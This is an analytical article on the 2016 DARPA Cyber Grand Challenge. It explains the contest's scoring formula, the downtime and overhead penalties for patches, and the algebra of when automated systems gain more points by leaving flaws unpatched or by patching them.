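# Patch-withholding and scoring strategy in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

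## What was the Cyber Grand Challenge, and what did its machines have to decide?

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest between computer systems that find, exploit and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched it in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each of the seven systems in the final defended a server running the same programs as the others, and earned points for keeping those programs working, keeping intruders out and breaking into rivals' copies. The format comes from capture the flag, a game that human hackers play at security conferences. DARPA's final was the first in which all the players were machines.

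DARPA wanted to show that machines could find and fix software flaws in seconds. On the day of the final, it described bug-hunting as a craft still done by hand and cited estimates that a flaw survives for ten months on average before anyone finds and fixes it. Its example was Heartbleed, which had left about half a million secure web servers open to theft by the time a fix came out in spring 2014, nearly two and a half years after the bug first appeared.

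### The seven finalists

According to DARPA (2015), 104 teams registered in 2014. Two dry runs reduced them to 28, which entered a qualifying event in June 2015. The organisers gave each system 24 hours to work on 131 previously unseen programs, all with planted flaws. For each program, a system could return a repaired version and an input that made the original crash. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by four of the organisers, describes the event as approximating a single round of the final. The seven highest scorers advanced to the final.

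Each finalist has a team name and a machine name, and writers on the contest use them interchangeably. The details about the people come from DARPA's brochure for the final, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*.

| Team | System | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | Mayhem | A Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University |
| TECHx | Xandra | The firm GrammaTech, of Ithaca, New York, with the University of Virginia |
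| Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | A hacking team that began in a lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara |
| Deep Red | Rubeus | Engineers from the defence company Raytheon, in Arlington, Virginia |
| CodeJitsu | Galactica | Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, the firm Cyberhaven and Syracuse University |
| CSDS | Jima | Two researchers, Jia Song and Jim Alves-Foss, in Moscow, Idaho |
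| Disekt | Crspy | A capture-the-flag team from Athens, Georgia |

Mayhem won, with Xandra second and Mechanical Phish third.

### The day of the final

The machines played from 9:00 a.m. to 6:13 p.m. Las Vegas time, according to the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the public archive of the contest's data. An audience of 5,000 watched a sped-up replay that began at 5:00 p.m. and caught up with the live game at the end.

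By then the teams had only been able to watch for more than a day. Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016), their remote access to the machines ended at 3 p.m. on 3 August. Staff then removed the cables and certified an air gap, a physical separation between the contest's network and every other. After that, a system might have to play several games, with no notice of which was the real final.

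In 2015, DARPA asked for comments on several options, one of which would have let a team debug its system mid-contest if it gave up all further points on every service it had already seen. In May 2016, DARPA ruled that the machines would play every round alone. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), which was effectively the rulebook, includes both the options and the ruling. Programmers therefore had to decide before the contest how their systems would handle patches for software they had never seen.

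The contest had 96 rounds, although Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, counted 95. The organisers and the archive give 96, and the pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, found 96 folders in DARPA's published data. The folders are numbered from 0, so the last round is round 95, which probably explains the lower figure. The rounds took nine hours and twelve minutes, or about five and three-quarter minutes each, including the short unscored breaks.

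### A service, a flaw, an exploit and a patch

A service is a program, such as an email server, that waits for someone to connect over a network and then does a job for them. DARPA gave the teams sample services for practice. A small one, CADET_00001, sends a message to whoever connects and then reads their reply. One team reported, in a question in DARPA's *Event FAQ*, that the program crashed when they typed a very large number of characters.

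The flaw behind a crash like that is usually that the programmer set aside a fixed amount of memory for the input and never checked the input's length. Extra characters then spill into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction the program will run. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the program jump to an address they choose. An input that does this, or a small program that delivers it, is an exploit. A patch is a change to the service that fixes the flaw. Here, checking the input's length would be enough.

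Turning the flaw into a working exploit takes further effort, as the same team discovered. When they sent the same characters from an automated script, nothing crashed. DARPA explained that the script closed the connection immediately after sending them. The service, which sends a message before reading input, could not deliver that message and shut down cleanly without reading the dangerous characters.

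In the contest's terms, a *challenge set* is one service, made of one or more binaries (programs in the form the processor runs, without readable source code). The *original binary* is the flawed version that every team receives, and a *replacement binary* is a team's patched version. A *proof of vulnerability* is an exploit, a program that attacks a rival's copy of a service and demonstrates the flaw to the referee. The competing machines were called *cyber reasoning systems*.

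In the qualifying event, a crash of the right kind was enough proof. The final required one of two stronger demonstrations. In the first, the attacker had to crash the service at a memory address agreed beforehand with the referee's software, with a second agreed value in one of the processor's registers. In the second, the attacker had to read out four consecutive bytes of secret data that the organisers had placed in the service's memory and that changed each time the program started. Price and colleagues describe these as stand-ins for taking control of a machine and stealing a secret from it. A team could not just delete the secret from its own copy, because the service might need it. DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the guide for those who wrote the services, suggested using the data as a store of passwords, for example, or as the plan of a maze in a game.

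### The life of one service

Suppose the referee releases a new service in round 20. In that round, all seven servers start running the original binary, and the referee starts sending *polls*, ordinary requests that test whether the service still works. Each system can download the binary and start analyzing it. Mechanical Phish did this by combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs the program on many altered inputs to see which ones break it. It can handle large programs but gets stuck at checks such as a password. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that pass the check, but it slows down badly as programs grow.

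Systems may submit exploits and patches to the organisers straight away, but may not send anything directly to a rival's server. An exploit runs in the round after its submission, so the first can run in round 21. A patch submitted in round 20 or 21 takes the service down for all of round 22 and takes effect in round 23. Even the fastest system must therefore run the original binary on its server in round 21.

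After this opening, patches followed a regular timetable. If a system submitted a patch in round 30, for example, the service was down in round 31 and scored zero for that round. The organisers also published the patch to all six rivals in round 31, and it went live in round 32. While the service was down, no exploit could reach it, and according to Team Shellphish, the patching team's own exploits against that service were not launched either. DARPA published patches to stop teams from hiding a vulnerability instead of fixing it. Rivals could search the new version for vulnerabilities the patch had missed, and the rules did not prevent them from copying parts of it.

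A system could also submit a network filter, a set of rules that blocks or alters suspicious traffic before it reaches the service. Filters caused the same downtime as patches and were also published. Only two teams used them.

To attack, a system could launch a proof of vulnerability up to ten times a round against each rival's copy of a service, and could prepare a different one for each rival. The referee mixed these attacks in with the polls and reported to the attacker which had worked.

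DARPA promised to plan at least ten rounds for each service and never to bring back a retired one, but it did not tell the systems in advance when a service would be retired. Price and colleagues count 82 challenge sets in the final. In fuzyll's data, about 15 of them were live in a typical round, half the permitted maximum of 30. These figures give an average life of about 17 rounds, or roughly an hour and forty minutes.

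### What a system could and could not observe

Everything a system learned about the game came through a single interface and a feed of network traffic. From Team Shellphish's list, each system received:

- the services currently in play;
- the slowdown, extra memory use and loss of function in its own patched services;
- the signal with which any of its own services had crashed;
- a copy of most of the traffic to its server, including all the exploits and most of the polls;
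- every rival's replacement binaries and network filters;
- the results of its own exploits;
- the overall score of every team in each round.

This is generous for capture the flag, where teams cannot normally read their opponents' patches. But a system received no message when a rival successfully exploited one of its services. Crash signals were only a hint, because a service might crash when an exploit worked, when one partly worked and crashed the program without hitting the agreed values, or when the system's own patch was faulty. An exploit that only reads four bytes need not cause a crash.

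The traffic feed contained the successful attacks, but they were unlabeled and mixed in with thousands of legitimate requests. Some systems also launched generic attacks whenever they had no working exploit, and Price and colleagues point out that these could hide real ones. A drop in a system's own score might indicate a successful attack, but the score covered all the live services together, so the drop would not show which one a rival had broken into.

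DARPA also refused to supply a key to which opponent was which, so a system could not easily apply what its makers knew about a particular opponent, such as Mayhem. Teams could try out the scoring software before the final, but DARPA withdrew that access for the contest itself. A system could estimate how much a patch would slow a service, but it received the official figure only once the patch was running.

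### Now, later or never

Suppose a system has found a flaw like the one in CADET_00001 and has a replacement binary ready. The service's score in each round is the product of three numbers, for availability, security and success against rivals, so a round with the service down scores zero regardless of the other two numbers.

If the system submits the patch now, it is certain to lose points for that round, and it gives six rivals a copy to study. In return, it gets protection against an exploit that may never come, for an unknown number of rounds. It can instead wait for some sign of an attack before submitting the patch. If no rival ever finds the flaw, it keeps the points that patching would have lost. But it has to recognise the attack from crash signals and unlabelled traffic, and even if it responds promptly, the service stays exposed for the rest of the round in which it submits the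 patch. The third option is to leave the original binary running, with a known flaw, until the referee retires the service.

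## How did the scoring rule charge for a patch?

In the final, each team earned a separate score for every service in every round:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

A team's total was the sum of these scores over all the services and all 96 rounds. Price and colleagues multiplied the three terms because they considered them equally important and did not want a team to win by excelling at only one. The factor of 100 only changes the scale. DARPA confirmed to one team that a score of 4 would appear as 400 in the contest's interface.

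fuzyll noticed two contradictory versions of the scoring formula on the live broadcast, could not find it in the rules or the event documents, and eventually found it in a small graphic in the brochure for the final. Price and colleagues later published the same formula, a product of three terms. DARPA's *Scores as of this round*, a page from the contest's official results, gives 400 as the most a team could earn from one service in one round.

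The security term is 2 if none of the six rivals exploited the service in that round and 1 if any did, no matter how many.

The evaluation term is 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the team exploited on the same service. With six rivals, each victim adds a sixth, so a team that exploits two rivals has an evaluation term of 1.33. Because the terms multiply, each victim adds about 33 points for a team whose own copy is working and secure, and about 17 for a team whose own copy a rival is exploiting.

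The availability term runs from 0, for a service that is down or useless, to 1, for a service that works properly and uses hardly any extra resources. These four cases cover most of what could happen to a service in a round:

| State of the service | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, no rival exploits it, and the team exploits all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
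| Original binary, no rival exploits it, and the team has no exploit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Original binary, at least one rival exploits it, and the team has no exploit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The team has just replaced it | 0 | any | any | 0 |

No term in the formula rewarded a patch directly. A team could earn the full 400 points with the original binary, as long as no rival exploited it. A patch could raise a team's own score only by keeping the security term at 2 when it would otherwise have dropped to 1. But a team that patched a service lost that service's score for one round, and might keep losing points in every later round if the patched program was slower or faulty.

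### The lasting penalty for a slower or broken program

Availability is the lower of a program's functionality and performance scores. A program that scores 0.8 for functionality and 0.9 for performance has an availability of 0.8.

The functionality score depended on the share of polls that the program answered correctly. Each service's author wrote a generator that could produce thousands of polls, each with a way of checking the reply. According to DARPA, a poll could also fail because the program took too long to answer, so a very slow patch could lower both the functionality and performance scores.

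The performance score depends on overhead, the extra resources that the program uses compared with a baseline. If the baseline program needs 100 units of memory and the patched one needs 110, the overhead is 10%. In the final, the organisers calculated four figures for each service and used the largest:

- the memory overhead;
- the overhead in processor time;
- the overhead in wall time, which is the time that passes on a clock while the service answers;
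- a quarter of the overhead in file size.

Only the largest overhead figure counted, so a patch that slowed a program by 8% could also use 8% more memory without a further penalty. The first 5% carried no penalty. A file could grow by 20% before it was penalised, because the organisers divided that overhead by four. This is why Team Shellphish list the penalty-free overhead as 20% for file size and 5% for memory and running time.

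Price and colleagues had allowed 10% in the qualifier. They lowered this to be closer to what the industry already expected of security products. They also added wall time for the final to measure the delay from network filters, which run outside the service and do not use its processor time.

Beyond the free allowance, the score fell along a curve as overhead rose. In the qualifier, it fell more than proportionally and reached zero at 100% overhead, so a program that took twice as long as the baseline earned nothing.

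A small loss of availability adds up over several rounds. If a patch leaves a service with an availability of 0.9, no rival exploits the service, and the team has no exploit of its own, the team earns 180 points a round instead of 200. After ten rounds, it has lost 200 points, as many as it lost in the round when the service was down.

### The downtime round

A team that replaced a service's binary lost its entire score for that service for one round, no matter how good the patch was. DARPA published this rule in January 2016, about six months before the final, after inviting public comments on the format. The score was a product that included availability, which was zero during the downtime round. The organisers also held back the team's own exploits against that service, but the team lost nothing extra because a successful exploit would have scored zero anyway.

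A team that patched a service lost the points the service would otherwise have earned during the downtime round. That was 200 points for an ordinary unexploited service, 400 if the team was exploiting all six rivals, and 100 if the service was already being exploited. For a team without an exploit, one round of downtime on a secure service therefore lost as many points as two rounds of being exploited.

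Price and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. The delay gave rivals a round to study the new binary before it went live. The zero score was meant to reflect real life, where downtime is costly and companies rarely tolerate it. They also wanted to discourage teams from frequently replacing programs as a defence. Without a penalty, a team might have rearranged its programs every round so that rivals' exploits were always out of date.

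A team lost a round to downtime whenever it changed a binary, even to restore the original. DARPA confirmed that a team could resubmit an identical file without losing its score, but removing a patch required a second downtime round. If the service was unexploited and the team had no exploits of its own, patching and then reverting therefore lost it 400 points, plus whatever it lost while the bad patch was running.

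The downtime is visible in fuzyll's round-by-round scores. Mechanical Phish earned 2,575 points in round 1 and 850 in round 2, the first round in which a service could be down for a patch. Round 2 had the original ten services and four new ones. Four working services at 200 points each would have earned 800, so Mechanical Phish had probably replaced nearly all of the original ten at once.

Under DARPA's timetable, the service was down for the round after a team submitted a patch, and the patch ran from the next round. Price and colleagues describe this schedule as a one-round delay, counting only the round of downtime. Team Shellphish count from the round of submission and write that patches went live two rounds later.

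Team Shellphish also write that a team could field a patch in the third round of a service's life. They must mean that the third was the earliest round in which the service could be down for patching, because the patched program could not run until the fourth.

### Why an unpatched program scored zero in the qualifier

In the qualifying event of June 2015, a team earned nothing for a program it left unpatched. The score was again the product of availability, security and evaluation, but the organisers attacked every submitted program with their own *reference exploits*, which the programs' developers had written to show that the flaws they had planted were real.

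If a program blocked none of the reference exploits, its security term was zero. Otherwise the term was

security = 1 + ½ × (reference score + consensus score)

The reference score measured how well the program withstood the organisers' exploits. The consensus score was 1 if the program withstood all the other teams' exploits, and 0 otherwise. A patch that stopped every reference exploit but failed to stop a rival's exploit would therefore have a security term of 1.5. The evaluation term was 2 if the team had found a working exploit against the original program, and 1 otherwise.

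The organisers wanted their own exploits to count for more than the competitors', because anyone could enter the qualifier online. A team could have registered several fake rivals, had them submit exploits that the team already knew how to block, and earned a high security score without fixing any of the planted flaws.

Price and colleagues work out what four simple strategies would earn in each event. For the final, they imagine a contest with only two teams, in which the other team does nothing. These are the scores for one service, before multiplying by 100:

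| Strategy | Qualifier | Final, against a rival that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and exploit | 4 | 4 |
| Patch only | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the qualifier, a perfect patch raised a team's score from 0 to 2. In the final, it made no difference in this example because the other team never attacked. The figures for the final leave out the downtime round, which would put a team that only patched behind a team that did nothing.

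The organisers dropped the reference exploits from the final because they expected teams to keep changing their programs in response to attacks. An exploit written for the original binary often fails against a changed one, so the reference exploits would probably have stopped working after the first replacement. Price and colleagues preferred to rely on the exploits that the competing machines produced during the game.

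This is a good reason not to use reference exploits to judge a replaced program, but it applies less strongly to a program that a team has never replaced. The exploits would have kept working against the original binary in every round, so the organisers could have used them to take points from any team that left a planted flaw in place. Price and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the exploits might have given teams more reason to patch.

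They do not discuss a practical difficulty. The traffic feed included every exploit, so a reference exploit launched during the final might have given all seven systems a working attack to copy, unless the organisers had kept it out.

Without the reference exploits, a team lost points for a flaw only if a rival exploited it. The value of a patch now depended on the abilities of six other machines, which a team could only guess at. In the qualifier, a team had known that every program would be tested against a working exploit, even if no other competitor could find one.

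### Why teams could not calculate the charge in advance

A team knew that it would lose one round's score to downtime when it patched, and could estimate how much that was. The lasting penalty was much harder to estimate, because teams got the official figure only once the patch was running.

Part of the difficulty was deliberate. DARPA had published the penalty curves for the qualifier. When it answered a question in October 2015 about whether it would do the same for the final, it promised only the temporary access to its scoring software and more information through its FAQ. Team Shellphish went into the final knowing how much overhead carried no penalty, but not how quickly they would lose points beyond that.

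DARPA kept the measuring software itself secret throughout, arguing that nobody could guarantee the integrity of code that competitors could study. Price and colleagues add that the organisers wanted to stop teams from gaming the measurements. They later concluded that the secrecy had led some teams to model the rule incorrectly.

The security company Trail of Bits had already made a damaging mistake of this kind in the qualifier. Its *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) compares the company's measurements with the official ones. The company had estimated that its worst-performing patching method typically added 33% to processor time and 69% to memory use, so it worked on saving memory, even when that increased processor time. The official figures for its patches were 76% for processor time and 28% for memory. By its own calculations the company would have scored 106 points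 and come second, but its official score was 21.36, which put it ninth, two places short of the final.

Secrecy was only partly to blame for this. Teams could use the official measuring system at two practice events, in December 2014 and April 2015, but Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working until after the second. The company concluded that it should have tested earlier.

DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* explains how to make rough estimates by running the polls against the old program and the new one and comparing their total processor time. For memory, it averages two ratios, one comparing the programs' peak memory use and the other comparing how often each program had to wait while the operating system gave it access to a block of memory. According to the guide, the official measurements are more precise.

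It also mentions the more basic problem that the organisers measured patches against a version of the program that a human expert had fixed, while competitors had only the flawed original to compare with. When teams complained about the strict limits in 2015, DARPA defended this baseline by saying that the expert's version proved an efficient patch was possible. Price and colleagues, however, describe the free allowance in the qualifier as a margin over the *original* binary. The difference between the two baselines may not have mattered much for a flaw that an expert could fix with one extra check, but teams could not measure it.

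Accuracy mattered more because the programs were small. An operating system allocates memory in fixed blocks called pages, so a patch that needs slightly more memory may take up a whole extra page. If a program uses fewer than 20 pages, one more page puts it over the 5% allowance. Price and colleagues write that for some services a single additional page might have reduced the availability score to zero. Very short running times caused the same problem, since a few extra instructions could be a large fraction of the total.

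Before the qualifier, teams had asked DARPA to measure memory less strictly. It refused, saying that human experts had always been good at using few memory pages. The organisers did try to make the programs larger by building an unnecessary PDF file into each one, along with code that did a calculation on it, but teams could remove this padding.

Team Shellphish could not measure overhead accurately enough to use the 5% allowance with confidence. Their own results differed by about 10% from those in DARPA's practice sessions, and the official figures for the same binary changed from round to round. The team responded by using the worst figure they had seen for each patching method. They eventually stopped measuring the performance of individual patches during the final and relied on methods that had done well in earlier tests.

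Mechanical Phish's patches failed more often in the final than its developers' tests had suggested. In tests on programs from the qualifier, fewer than 2% of the patches broke the program or pushed its performance below 85%, the level at which the developers planned to withdraw a patch. In the final, Mechanical Phish patched 78 services and withdrew the patches for 17, ten because the program no longer worked and seven because it was too slow.

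### Noise and interference between services

Some of the variation had nothing to do with patches. In round 1, all seven teams were running the same 13 original binaries, because no replacement could yet have taken effect, and fuzyll's data contain no successful exploits for that round. Each team should have earned exactly 2,600 points, but only Rubeus did. The other six earned between 2,575 and 2,583, a loss of up to 1%.

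Team Shellphish looked at this over the whole game. They took the availability of every service in its first round, when no team could have patched it, and averaged the scores for each team:

| Team | Average availability in a service's first round |
|---|---|
| CSDS | 0.9985 |
| ForAllSecure | 0.9978 |
| Disekt | 0.9975 |
| TECHx | 0.9973 |
| CodeJitsu | 0.9971 |
| Deep Red | 0.9917 |
| Shellphish | 0.9824 |

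The gap between the highest and the lowest is 1.6 percentage points. If a handicap of that size had applied to all of Mechanical Phish's 254,452 points, it would have lost about 4,000 points, more than the 2,693 that separated it from fourth place. Team Shellphish argue that if the luckiest and unluckiest teams had swapped luck, the effect would have exceeded the difference between second and third place. But this assumes that a disadvantage in a service's first round lasted for the rest of the service's life, which their table does not show.

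They also describe the differences as pure luck, arguing that a team could not influence the score of a program it had not yet patched. That is doubtful, because all of a team's services ran on the same server. A faulty patch for one service could slow down a newly arrived one, so a low first-round average may partly reflect a team's own earlier patches. In round 1, before any patches had taken effect, five of the other six teams were only 2 to 8 points ahead of Mechanical Phish, which also suggests that something later in the game widened the gap.

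In June 2016, before the final, a team told DARPA that overloading its network filter had slowed all of its services, and asked for a separate filtering device for each service. DARPA refused because defenders in the real world also have to share limited resources. After the contest, some teams told the organisers that they had avoided filters because they could not predict the performance penalty.

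This interference hurt Mechanical Phish in the middle of the game. In round 39 it patched a service called NRFIN_00066, and in the next two rounds the performance scores of all its other patched services dropped sharply. The system evaluated each service separately, so it treated all of those patches as bad and restored the original binaries, which took each service down for a round. According to fuzyll's data, its score fell from 2,792 in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40, 1,160 in round 41 and 1,600 in round 42, before recovering to 2,597. Both the slowdown and the downtime contributed to these losses, but the available scores don't show how much each contributed.

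Team Shellphish heard of similar trouble from Deep Red and CodeJitsu. Price and colleagues confirm that at least two teams hurt the performance of their own services with flawed replacements, and that one system withdrew good patches because an unrelated service was using too much processor time. A system could not tell from a low availability score whether its patch was at fault, and if it guessed wrong, it lost another round's points.

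## When does leaving a flaw unpatched score more than fixing it?

Take one service, and a system that has a patch ready for it. Suppose the system can either submit the patch now or run the original binary until the referee retires the service, and ignore the measurement noise for the moment. Three quantities decide which option scores more:

- n, the number of rounds left, starting with the one in which the service would be down;
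- q, the chance in each of those rounds that at least one rival exploits the original binary;
- a, the availability of the service once the patch is running.

An unpatched service has a security term of 1 with probability q and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 − q. Over n rounds, waiting scores

n(2 − q)

Patching scores nothing in the first round. In the remaining n − 1 rounds, the security term is 2 and the availability is a, so patching scores

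2a(n − 1)

To turn either total into points, multiply it by 100 and by the evaluation term. If the evaluation term is the same in every round, this makes no difference to the comparison. The two totals are equal when

q = 2 − 2a(n − 1)/n

This is the break-even exploit rate. Above it, patching scores more. Below it, the team does better to leave the flaw alone.

| Availability after the patch | Break-even rate with 10 rounds left | Break-even rate with 30 rounds left |
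|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The top row is for a patch that uses no more resources than the rules allow without penalty. Such a patch raises the score only if rivals would otherwise exploit the service in more than two of the remaining rounds, whether 10 or 30 remain, because the downtime loses 200 points and each exploited round loses 100. A patch that leaves availability at 0.95 has to prevent about three exploited rounds out of 10, or five out of 30. At 0.85, it has to prevent nearly five out of 10, or nearly 11 out of 30.

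The formula can also be written as 2a/n + 2(1 − a). The first term is the penalty for downtime, which shrinks the longer the service runs, and the second is a lasting penalty that stays the same. For a patch with an availability of 0.85, the second term alone is 0.30, so if the exploit rate is below 0.30, the patch is not worthwhile however long the service runs. At an availability of 0.5 or less, patching loses points even if a rival would have exploited the service in every round.

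No system knew n in advance, but both totals are linear in n, so a system could use the number of rounds it expected. A service could be down for patching in its third round at the earliest, so an average life of about 17 rounds leaves 15, and the break-even rate for a perfect patch is 0.13. A cautious system that counted on only the promised ten rounds would have had eight left and a break-even rate of 0.25.

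### When the patch is faulty

The formula assumes that the patch works. A patch can fail by not stopping the exploit, for instance because the attacker adapts. If this happens with probability f, the average security term of the patched service is 2 − fq, and the break-even rate becomes

q = (2n − 2a(n − 1)) / (n − af(n − 1))

With ten rounds left and a patch that does not reduce availability, a 50% chance that the patch fails raises the break-even rate from 0.20 to 0.36.

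A patch can also break the program, which is worse. Suppose the system detects the fault at the end of the patch's first live round and resubmits the original binary in the next. The service is then down for one round, faulty for two and down for a fourth, after which it is as vulnerable as before. Mechanical Phish withdrew its patches for 17 of 78 services (22%). If 22% of patches fail this way and score nothing in all four rounds, the break-even rate rises to 0.38 with ten rounds left and 0.14 with 30. This estimate is pessimistic because a patch that is only slow still earns some points.

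The same reasoning shows when to withdraw a patch. If the service has n rounds left, keeping the patch scores 2an and restoring the original scores (n − 1)(2 − q). Restoring is better only if

q < 2 − 2an/(n − 1)

With 20 rounds left, a system should withdraw a patch with an availability of 0.85 if it expects an exploit rate below 0.21. Withdrawing one with an availability of 0.95 is not worthwhile even if no rival would attack, because the second round of downtime cancels out the gain. Mechanical Phish's fixed 85% limit did not depend on how long the service had left or how likely an attack was.

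### When the attack comes late or never

If a system must patch now or never, only the expected number of exploited rounds matters, so an exploit that first appears in the last two rounds of a service's life loses no more points than the downtime round. But a system can also wait and patch later. If a rival has a working exploit and will use it in every round, q is 1, so leaving the flaw unpatched scores n and patching still scores 2a(n − 1). A perfect patch then scores more when more than two rounds remain. A patch with an availability of 0.95 or 0.85 scores more with three or more rounds left, and one with an availability of 0.6 needs more than six.

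Patching in advance loses 200 points for certain. A system that patches only after an attack loses those 200 points only if the attack comes, plus 100 for each exploited round before the service goes down. Call the chance of ever being attacked p, and the number of exploited rounds before the downtime d. For a perfect patch, reacting costs less than patching in advance if

p < 2/(2 + d)

With the fastest possible response, d is 1, and reacting is better unless more than two thirds of services are attacked. If the system takes an extra round to respond, the threshold falls to one half.

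Price and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the algebra. They argue that patching in advance can be best when rivals exploit many services, and that patching in response to an attack is best when they exploit few. In the final, competitors exploited 20 of the 82 services, so the organisers think reacting would have scored more. With p at 20/82, or 24%, the formula gives a threshold of about six rounds for d. A system could have let rivals exploit a service for about six rounds before taking it down to patch it, and still have done as well as one that patched everything at once. The chance of an attack on any single team was probably lower than 24%, since a service counts among the 20 even if rivals exploited it against only one team.

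This assumes that a system can recognise an attack. A system loses 200 points for a false alarm, the same as for any other unnecessary patch, so one that patches after every crash will lose points on services that nobody has exploited. A system that misses an attack loses 100 points a round for the rest of the service's life.

### When the team has a working exploit

The evaluation term cancels out of the comparison only if it stays constant. A team that is exploiting all six rivals loses 400 points in a downtime round. If all six are about to patch, later rounds will be worth half as much, so patching now gives up the most valuable round. For a perfect patch in this extreme case, the break-even rate with n rounds left is 4/(n + 1), or 0.36 with ten rounds left and 0.13 with 30.

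A team should hold back a patch only if its exploit is about to become less useful. If the exploit would keep working until the service retired, delay would gain nothing, since the team would lose a 400-point round whenever it patched. Exploits were most likely to become less useful at the start of a service's life. If a rival patched as early as the rules allowed, an exploit could hit the rival's original binary only in the second round. Rivals that waited a round longer were still vulnerable in the third. Mechanical Phish therefore held its patch back for a round if it had an exploit ready in the service's second round.

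### What opponents learn, and why points were not quite the goal

So far, q has been a fixed number. In reality, it depends partly on what the team itself does.

When DARPA published a replacement binary, rivals could compare it with the original and use the changed instructions as a clue to where the flaw was. If the patch was sound, an exploit built from this clue would not work against the patching team, but it could work against the other teams. The patching team would lose no points directly, but one of its rivals would gain some. A rival could also learn how to fix the flaw, which would block any exploit the patching team was using against it.

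Team Shellphish doubts that teams did much heavy analysis of their opponents' patched binaries. A team could add code to its patches to crash or clog an opponent's analysis tools, so Shellphish ran its heavier analysis only on the original binaries, and it knows of no team that did otherwise.

Attacking carries a more direct risk, because the victim may copy the exploit from its traffic feed and send it back. Suppose a team running the original binary attacks all six rivals, and each has a 5% chance of copying the exploit and using it in every remaining round. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. That is above the break-even rate of 0.20 for a perfect patch with ten rounds left, so this risk alone would justify patching. Shellphish considered holding exploits back to prevent this, but they could not tell which opponents already had their own, so they decided to attack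 as early and as often as possible.

Prizes also depended on rank, with $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $750,000 for third. If a rival exploits a team's service, the team loses 100 points and the rival usually gains about 33. If the two are competing for the same place, the gap between them changes by about 133 points in every exploited round. This lowers the break-even rate for a perfect patch with ten rounds left from 0.20 to 0.15.

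Rank also affects how much risk a team should take. If a team has no exploit for a service and ten rounds remain, a perfect patch guarantees 1,800 points, while waiting gives anything from 1,000 to 2,000. A team with a narrow lead late in the game might reasonably take the 1,800 even if waiting had a slightly higher average, while a team just behind it might gamble on waiting. Much of the luck would have evened out across the 82 services, so rank probably mattered only near the end.

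### The four policies that Shellphish considered

In the months before the final, Team Shellphish compared four policies.

The simplest strategy was never to patch. This avoids downtime and the risk of breaking a program, but the team loses 100 points in every round that a rival exploits the flaw. If a proportion p of services are exploited, each for L rounds on average, never patching loses an average of 100pL points per service. Always patching loses at least 200 points per service, so never patching is better whenever pL is less than 2.

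Team Shellphish thought that patching a service when it was exploited was the best policy in principle, but too difficult. Crash signals were unreliable, and the services' complex behavior made it hard to replay captured traffic to see what it did.

A third option was to patch immediately after attacking, on the assumption that an opponent could quickly steal the exploit. This policy requires no detection, because a team always knows when it has attacked. The team's own success is also evidence that other machines can find the flaw. However, a service stays unpatched if only rivals can exploit it, so the policy suits a team that is at least as good at finding exploits as its opponents.

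The last policy was to always patch, which makes sense if rivals will exploit most services. Team Shellphish expected them to exploit about 70%, based on the share of programs that competitors had crashed in the qualifier. Shellphish's own system was also exploiting about that share of DARPA's practice programs at the time.

If 70% had been right, always patching would have been a good choice. Even an ideal reactive system, which noticed every attack at once and was exploited for only one round, would have lost an average of 0.7 × 300 = 210 points per service, compared with 200 for patching everything. Never patching would also have lost more than patching everything if attacks lasted three rounds or more. But crashing a program is much easier than meeting the final's standard of proof, and the real figure was 24%. At that rate, the ideal reactive system loses an average of about 73 points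 per service. Never patching also beats always patching, unless rivals exploit each vulnerable service for more than eight rounds on average.

The policies therefore have different requirements. To choose between never and always patching, a team needs a rough estimate of how many services rivals will exploit and for how long. Patching when exploited requires a reliable detector, and patching after attacking requires a rough estimate of how much the machines' abilities overlap. Before August 2016, no one had seen these machines play against each other, so teams could only guess how much rivals would exploit their services and how much the machines' abilities overlapped.

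### A game-theoretic model

In *How Shall We Play a Game?* (2017), Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tried to calculate the best strategy instead of choosing from a list. Two of the six authors, Shellphish founder Giovanni Vigna and ForAllSecure leader David Brumley, had been rivals in the contest. The US National Security Agency named the paper the best scientific cybersecurity paper of 2017, from 28 nominations.

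Bao and colleagues started from an older model by Moore and colleagues, *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*. It describes a state that must both defend its own networks and attack others. Each player chooses once between keeping a flaw secret to use in attacks and disclosing it so that everyone can fix it. Moore and colleagues concluded that whoever finds the flaw first should attack. Bao and colleagues objected that real players can take several actions in sequence and do not know what their opponents have found.

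Their own model has two players who share one vulnerable program over a series of rounds. A player who knows about the flaw can attack, patch the flaw, or stockpile it by keeping it secret for later, while a player who doesn't know can only wait. Patching discloses the flaw to the opponent, who may then build an exploit from the patch and use it until every vulnerable machine has been fixed. After a patch comes out, players who know the flaw can only attack or do nothing. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

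Five quantities describe each player's skills and what is at stake. Most have a rough equivalent in the Cyber Grand Challenge:

| Quantity in the model | Nearest equivalent in the contest |
|---|---|
| Chance of discovering the flaw in each round | How good a system is at finding and exploiting flaws |
| Chance of copying an exploit that the opponent has just used | How well a system reads its traffic feed |
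| Share of the player's machines that are still vulnerable after a patch comes out | A single copy of the service, down for one round and then patched |
| Number of rounds needed to turn a published patch into an exploit | How quickly a system analyses rivals' replacement binaries |
| Gain from a successful attack in each round | Points from the evaluation term, and the victim's lost points |

Bao and colleagues define the third quantity as the share of machines already patched. But they multiply the attacker's gain by it, which makes sense only if it is the share not yet patched.

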